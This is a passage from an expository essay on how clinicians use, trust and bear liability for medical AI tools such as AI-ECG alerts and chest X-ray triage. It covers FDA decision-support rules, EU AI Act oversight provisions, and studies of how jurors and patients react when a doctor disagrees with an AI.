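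The arrangement was clearer at a public clinic in Singapore where an AI program sorted chest X-rays. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 family doctors there for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*. If the program classified an X-ray as normal, the doctor could look at it and send the patient home, and a radiologist would report on it by the next day. If the program classified it as abnormal, a radiologist read it the same day. Doctors could depart from either rule.

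The doctors liked the program best for normal X-rays and complained that it flagged too many others as abnormal. The clinic had set a low cut-off, which in an earlier test gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. Over ten weeks in 2025, the program flagged 410 of 587 X-rays. At the tested accuracy, about 64% of the X-rays would have to be truly abnormal to produce that many flags. This seems high for primary care, so the program probably had a higher false-alarm rate than in the test.

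Kuang and colleagues found that doctors who were confident in their own reading used the program to confirm what they saw and act sooner, while less confident doctors waited for the radiologist. One less confident doctor feared that she and the AI could both be wrong and that she could face legal consequences. If doctors need confidence in their own reading before they will act on an AI result, they may hesitate most over findings that they cannot see at all.

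The Singapore doctors felt reassured because a radiologist would check every X-ray. One said that without this check, all the responsibility would fall on the family doctor, which she thought unfair. An AI-ECG needs a different safeguard, because a cardiologist cannot confirm the finding by rereading the trace. A hospital could have its cardiology department receive the alerts and arrange the echocardiograms, so that a family doctor does not have to defend each decision alone.

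Many clinicians nevertheless want the final say. Fifteen of the 18 radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues stressed human oversight, and nine were willing to take full responsibility for errors involving AI. Four thought that the developers should be accountable, especially if the AI worked unsupervised. One of the Stockholm physicians proposed that AI-ECG results arrive in an inbox, like laboratory results, and count only after a physician had weighed them against the rest of the record and signed them. That physician would then be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. This procedure is reasonable if the signature means that the physician has chosen a sensible next step, since she cannot verify the prediction itself.

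### Telling the patient

Some of EAGLE's clinicians dreaded the conversation that followed an alert. One described phoning a patient unexpectedly to say that they might have heart failure "because a computer said so". Another imagined the patient asking how such a good doctor could have missed it. A third pointed out that even though a false alarm ends in good news, it also results in a bill for several thousand dollars.

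A clinician calling a patient about an alert could say that no doctor can see this problem on an ECG, which also answers the question of why it was missed. She could then say how many in 100 patients with the same alert turn out to have it, and that an ultrasound will show whether this patient does. Explaining how the neural network works would not make the call easier. But she needs local data to say how many patients have the problem, and EAGLE's clinicians had no guidelines on how to discuss false positives. Some of them thought patients would accept the result as they accept a blood test.

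Forecasts are a harder problem because doctors may have nothing to offer the patient. A Stockholm physician imagined an ECG that revealed a raised risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, in a 22-year-old. Another thought it would be unethical not to tell patients about a risk that doctors could reduce or delay. Allgårdh and colleagues point out that people who have genetic tests for cancer risk usually know that they are asking about their future health, whereas someone who has an ECG for chest pain does not. They want hospitals to decide in advance which findings to disclose and who should disclose them.

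Clinicians seem more comfortable with a grim prediction if they can act on it. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues asked clinicians about a model that predicts whether patients with advanced cancer will die within six months. The clinicians widely accepted it because it could prompt earlier conversations about what care a patient wants, but they were unsure how to communicate the prediction.

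### Good opinions and little use

Clinicians' favourable opinion of a tool is a poor predictor of how much they use it. In TORPEDO, an Australian trial, general practitioners received HealthTracker, a conventional program that calculates the risk of heart disease. Most who answered a survey found it easy to use and thought it improved care, but fewer than a third said they used it for more than half of eligible patients, according to *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*. No general practitioner answered at nine of the 30 practices with the program, so actual use may have been lower.

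People may also misremember why they acted. EAGLE's clinicians gave their interviews after they had finished using the tool, when an irritating series of emails is easier to recall than the reasoning about one patient. Clinicians who forgot about an alert may come up with another reason for not acting on it when an interviewer asks. Several groups independently described the same obstacles, which is good evidence that those obstacles exist. But the interviews cannot be used to estimate how many scans each obstacle prevented, and 29 people from one health system would be too few for that even if they remembered everything correctly.

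Barry and colleagues recommend collecting clinicians' views while they are using the tool. A hospital that sends follow-up emails asking clinicians why they did not order a scan, as in EAGLE, could scan a random sample of those patients, if they agreed. This would show how often patients who were not scanned because of "known heart disease" or "other priorities" had an undiagnosed weak ventricle.

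## Duty, liability and the case for deferring

Interviews can show why clinicians ignored an alert, but not whether they should have followed it. Suppose the physician reading the ordinary-looking ECG dismisses EchoNext's alert because she sees nothing wrong, and the patient returns three months later with heart failure. The program was better than her at this task, but nobody could have told her why it flagged this ECG. Philosophers disagree about whether she did anything wrong, and US and European rules only partly settle the question.

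### Acting on what medicine does not understand

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a tool's proven accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works, because medicine already judges treatments this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. The evidence that both drugs work comes from patients who took them. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, because extra heartbeats predict sudden death. A randomised trial then found that some of these drugs raised the death rate.

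Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made the argument more precise in 2021. They think a physician can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives correct results most of the time. She can judge reliability from tests of the software, its past successes and failures, and the opinions of experts who have examined it. But Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief does not settle what to do for the patient.

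Human readers' decisions are hard to explain too. In *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, Mazurowski (2021) repeats the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's example that people recognise a handwritten 2 at once but make up a story if pressed to explain how. Mazurowski also notes that hospitals rarely test radiologists on large sets of cases with known answers. Developers have to show that their program matches the average radiologist, a standard that about half of radiologists would fail.

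Mazurowski acknowledges that a radiologist's explanation can still help a colleague look at the image and reach the same conclusion. Hidden findings lack that safeguard. However, the physician also has less reason to reject the tool's alert, because an ordinary-looking trace gives her almost no evidence against it.

If doctors ought to use the best available source of knowledge, they might have a duty to rely on a sufficiently accurate program, much as a family doctor ought to rely on a specialist. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch examine this implication and find it troubling.

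A physician could meet such a duty without believing every alert. In the Russian sample, a patient with an alert had only about a 6% chance of having a weak ventricle. A physician who orders a scan whenever the chance is above 5% could think that patient was probably healthy and still order one.

The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. Drug trials often measure what happens to patients, while most tests of AI-ECGs measure agreement with an echocardiogram. An AI tool's accuracy can also change greatly from place to place, as the Mayo model's did between the Mayo Clinic and Russia. London allows for this variation, because he would limit each tool to tasks for which researchers have validated it. But few hospitals have the data to show that a tool is reliable for their own patients.

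### Reasons, exceptions and responsibility

Bjerring and Busch worry that relying on opaque programs conflicts with patient-centred care, in which the doctor explains the options and the patient chooses according to her own values. A doctor who doesn't know why a program produced its answer cannot explain the reasons to the patient.

This objection is weak when an echocardiogram can show whether the patient's heart is weak. The patient has to decide whether to have this painless ultrasound, and she can do that if she knows how many people with the same alert turn out to have a weak heart, what the scan costs and what would happen next. If the scan is abnormal, the doctor can cite it as the reason for treatment.

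A woman with a high five-year breast cancer score may face a harder choice, because her doctor might offer a preventive drug that has side effects, and no test will show whether she needs it. She could reasonably ask what raised her score and whether the drug would reduce that risk. Large prevention trials selected women using older risk calculators, which count factors such as age and family history, so the trials do not directly show how much the drugs help women selected by a mammogram program. An explanation of the score might help her doctor judge whether the trial results apply to her. Still, withholding a well-calibrated score because it lacks an explanation would leave her with even less information.

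Another objection to deferring is that a tool's record describes a population, and this patient may be an exception, as with any medical test. The case for deferring is stronger when the tool flags a problem than when it finds none, because a false alert is more likely to be noticed. If an alert is wrong about a patient, an echocardiogram will usually reveal the mistake, and she will have had one unnecessary scan. If the tool wrongly clears her, her physician may not order a scan, in which case nobody will learn of the error until she falls ill.

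The alarm also has to lead to a good test, and a REDMOD flag on a normal-looking pancreas does not yet lead to one. A false positive could mean years of scans and worry, so a physician has more reason to ask whether the tool's track record applies to her patient before she acts on the flag.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argued in 2020 that a clinician may follow an opaque algorithm simply to protect herself from blame. When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons, and one may find that the other noticed something important. A clinician cannot do this with an opaque algorithm. Joshua Hatherley argued the same year that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it as they trust a doctor, because it has no goodwill towards them and cannot take responsibility. He thinks trust between patients and doctors will suffer if doctors hand over their authority to such systems.

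In *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence*, a white paper from the European Society of Radiology, Neri, de Souza and colleagues (2019) raise a similar question of whether radiologists who validate an AI's output would remain responsible for a diagnosis whose basis they cannot examine.

When a confirmatory test is available, the physician and the developer can reasonably divide the responsibility. The physician can be responsible for using the tool on a suitable patient, for knowing roughly how often it is wrong, and for choosing a sensible next step, while the developer is responsible for the prediction. Doctors and laboratories already divide responsibility for blood tests this way.

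The division works less well for a forecast. If a program reports twice every woman's true risk of breast cancer, neither the doctor nor the patient can show this at the appointment, and it may take years of records to hold the developer to account. In the meantime, the doctor who discussed the score is the obvious person to blame. Lawton and colleagues have warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, absorbing blame for decisions they did not fully control.

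### The US exemption for advice a professional can review

US law uses a clinician's ability to review a program's advice to help decide whether the program is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
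- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A program that reports hidden findings might well fail the fourth condition, but EchoNext and PANDA fail the first one anyway. The FDA lists software that detects structural abnormalities from an ECG waveform as a device. Software that only measures heart rate from the waveform is also a device, even though any physician can check a heart rate. For images and ECGs, whether software counts as a device therefore depends on the type of input, not on whether the clinician can see the finding.

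The fourth condition is still a useful guide to what regulators mean by review. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the program, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The program should also give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected inputs. A physician could review all of this without being able to reproduce the result, and she needs much of it to judge an alert from EchoNext.

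However, the FDA also expects a recommendation to be based on information the professional can understand independently. A list of a patient's diagnoses meets that standard, but a faint pattern spread across twelve ECG leads probably does not.

The agency treats urgency as another obstacle, because a professional who must act immediately has no time to review the basis for the advice. Its definition of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt came, which can happen when a physician takes a missing alert as reassurance.

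The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The National Law Review reports that the first version removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third condition. Under the current version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One example is a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker. The FDA would still regulate it as a device if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

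A hidden finding could also reach exempt software indirectly. The FDA generally counts a medical device's results as medical information if people use them according to the device's labelling. A second program could therefore read EchoNext's notice in a patient's record and list options for follow-up. That program might qualify for the exemption because it never analysed the ECG. The physician could review the guideline behind the list but could not check the notice that prompted it.

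The guidance is not binding, and it covers which products the FDA regulates, not whether a physician should follow an alert. In a malpractice suit, the usual question is whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful physician would have, and courts rely heavily on expert witnesses to answer it. If most physicians start ordering an echocardiogram after an AI-ECG alert, ignoring such an alert will be harder to defend.

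### Human oversight in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, addresses the person who oversees the AI more directly. Its article on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers, the companies that supply "high-risk" systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems generally include medical AI tools that an outside body must assess before sale. Providers must enable the overseer to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected performance, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

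These requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

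Some tools may remain exempt even after that date. Under the European Union regulation, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. An AI-ECG already on sale in Europe could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

The requirements may also narrow. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 14, because other product laws already give equal protection. Hospitals must support their staff's AI literacy, but the 2026 amendment clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

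Lawyers doubt that the AI Act's mention of automation bias will achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that regulators will find it hard to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. They also think the Act focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

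Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. Clinicians in EAGLE and in the cardiologists' test of EchoNext seem more often to have given the tool too little weight. A provider might try to comply by printing a warning about automation bias on every alert. That could lead physicians to dismiss even more correct alerts about hidden findings, because they cannot tell which ones to doubt.

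### What an overseer can do without seeing the finding

A physician can always override an alert about a weak ventricle, but she usually lacks a good reason to. Overseeing an individual case therefore has to mean checking the circumstances around the prediction, such as whether the patient has a pacemaker or a recent echocardiogram.

An individual physician sees too few flagged patients to monitor the tool's performance well. Suppose the hospital buys new ECG machines, and the share of correct alerts falls from 34% to 17%. A physician who scans 15 flagged patients a year would expect to find about five weak ventricles before the change and two or three after it. If she treats two or fewer as a warning sign, she has only about an even chance of noticing the problem in a year, and about a 7% chance of a false warning in a normal year. A hospital that scans 600 flagged patients would see cases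 fall from about 204 to 102, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

The hospital is therefore better placed than the physician to meet Article 14's requirement to watch for unexpected performance. It could have its cardiology department collect the results of all scans, including those of a random sample of patients without alerts. This would be real oversight across hundreds of patients, but it could not show a physician whether a particular alert was wrong.

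A more radical approach is to stop having a person check every result. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes the complete report for chest X-rays it classifies as normal, without a radiologist, and sends the rest to a doctor. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it would have sent nearly two-thirds of the normal X-rays to a doctor (specificity 36.4%) but missed only about two in every 1,000 abnormal ones (sensitivity 99.8%).

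A hospital can audit the program at any time by having a radiologist read a sample of these X-rays. An AI-ECG is harder to audit because each check requires an echocardiogram. Its sensitivity is also far lower, at a pooled 86%. It would miss 140 of every 1,000 patients with a weak ventricle, too many for it to rule out the condition alone.

### How jurors and patients judge disagreement

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Bernstein and colleagues tested how using AI affects a radiologist's legal position. They asked online participants to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions, the radiologist had used no AI. In others, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

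Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Some also learned how often the AI's results were wrong, which tended to make them more sympathetic to the radiologist. That makes sense, because a patient's lawyer will present the one alert that was right. If only 6% of alerts are right, jurors should know that the physician who ignored this one had also seen many false ones.

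The study covers only missed disease. A physician who follows a false alarm may order an unnecessary ultrasound, but patients rarely sue when the result is normal. The jurors also decided on short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, so their answers do not predict how often real radiologists would lose in court.

Patients seem to react similarly when nobody yet knows who is right. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. The paper mentions Sybil, a model whose developers claim it can predict lung cancer up to six years before a radiologist could see it. But the experiment used a fictional program, LungDetect AI, which measured a nodule that the radiologist could also see.

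A low-risk reading meant a 7 mm nodule, a 1% to 2% chance of cancer and another CT scan in six months. A medium-risk reading meant a 9 mm nodule, a 5% to 15% chance and an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan. Each participant read one of four versions.

| Readings | Agreement with radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose the radiologist's recommendation | Rating of radiologist (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
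| Radiologist low, no AI | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Both low | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist medium, AI low | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist low, AI medium | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.82 |

Participants rated the radiologist lower only when she recommended less testing than the AI, and her rating did not rise when the AI agreed with her. The AI's higher reading also raised the share of participants who wanted an immediate PET-CT from 37% to 52%.

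People who usually want as much medical care as possible, about 40% of the sample, particularly disliked the radiologist who recommended less care than the AI did. But she was not viewed significantly more favorably by those who prefer to avoid unnecessary care.

Some of this reaction is reasonable. Participants were not told how accurate the AI or the radiologist was. If one estimate of the chance of cancer is 1% to 2% and another is 5% to 15%, a sensible patient might settle on something in between and want the extra scan. The results therefore do not show that people blame radiologists unfairly. The participants were also members of an online panel rather than patients, and they rated satisfaction, not legal fault.

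Dismissing an AI alert would be even harder to defend if the clinician could not see the finding herself. The radiologist in this experiment could have shown the patient where she measured the nodule. A physician who dismisses an alert about a weak ventricle can only show an ECG trace that looks normal, and the patient's lawyer can argue that this is no evidence the ventricle was healthy.

### Testing too much, or avoiding the tool

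Madanay and colleagues suggest that clinicians may feel pressure to agree with AI, or to recommend more than it does, which could lead to unnecessary tests and biopsies. For AI-ECGs, the extra tests would often be worthwhile, and fear of blame could partly correct clinicians' tendency in EAGLE to rely on the AI too little.

Where the disease is rare, testing out of the same fear would waste money. If an alert leaves only a 2.4% chance of a weak ventricle, a physician with a 5% threshold has no medical reason to order the scan. If physicians order it anyway to protect themselves, they will perform about 42 scans, costing roughly $75,000, for each case they find. For a flagged pancreas, defensive testing could mean needle biopsies, which can injure healthy people.

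Fear of blame could also discourage clinicians from using a tool at all. Suppose the physicians at a practice miss 60 of 100 patients with weak ventricles without AI. They adopt a tool that flags 48 of the 60, and they scan 24 of those. They now miss only 36 patients, but 24 of them have an ignored alert in their records. The tool would reduce the expected number of successful lawsuits if an ignored alert less than doubles a patient's chance of suing successfully.

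If a radiologist could have seen a nodule, the patient's chance of winning a lawsuit may already be substantial, so an ignored alert might not double it. But a patient whose ECG looked normal has almost no case without the tool, because no careful physician would have noticed the weak ventricle. An ignored alert could give him a case. The practice would save 24 patients from a missed diagnosis and still face more legal risk than it did without the tool. Its safest legal choices would be to scan everyone the tool flags or to leave the tool off.

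If similar practices start using AI-ECGs routinely, not having one may become legally risky too, because a patient could argue that a careful practice would have had it. Until then, physicians might also avoid blame by leaving results unopened or by preferring systems that delete them.

A hospital can reduce both kinds of defensive behaviour with a written policy that makes an echocardiogram the default after an alert and lists acceptable reasons for cancelling it. A physician who followed that policy could explain her decision to a court without pretending she had been able to check the prediction. The policy would also have to let physicians order the scan when they suspect heart failure in a patient without an alert.
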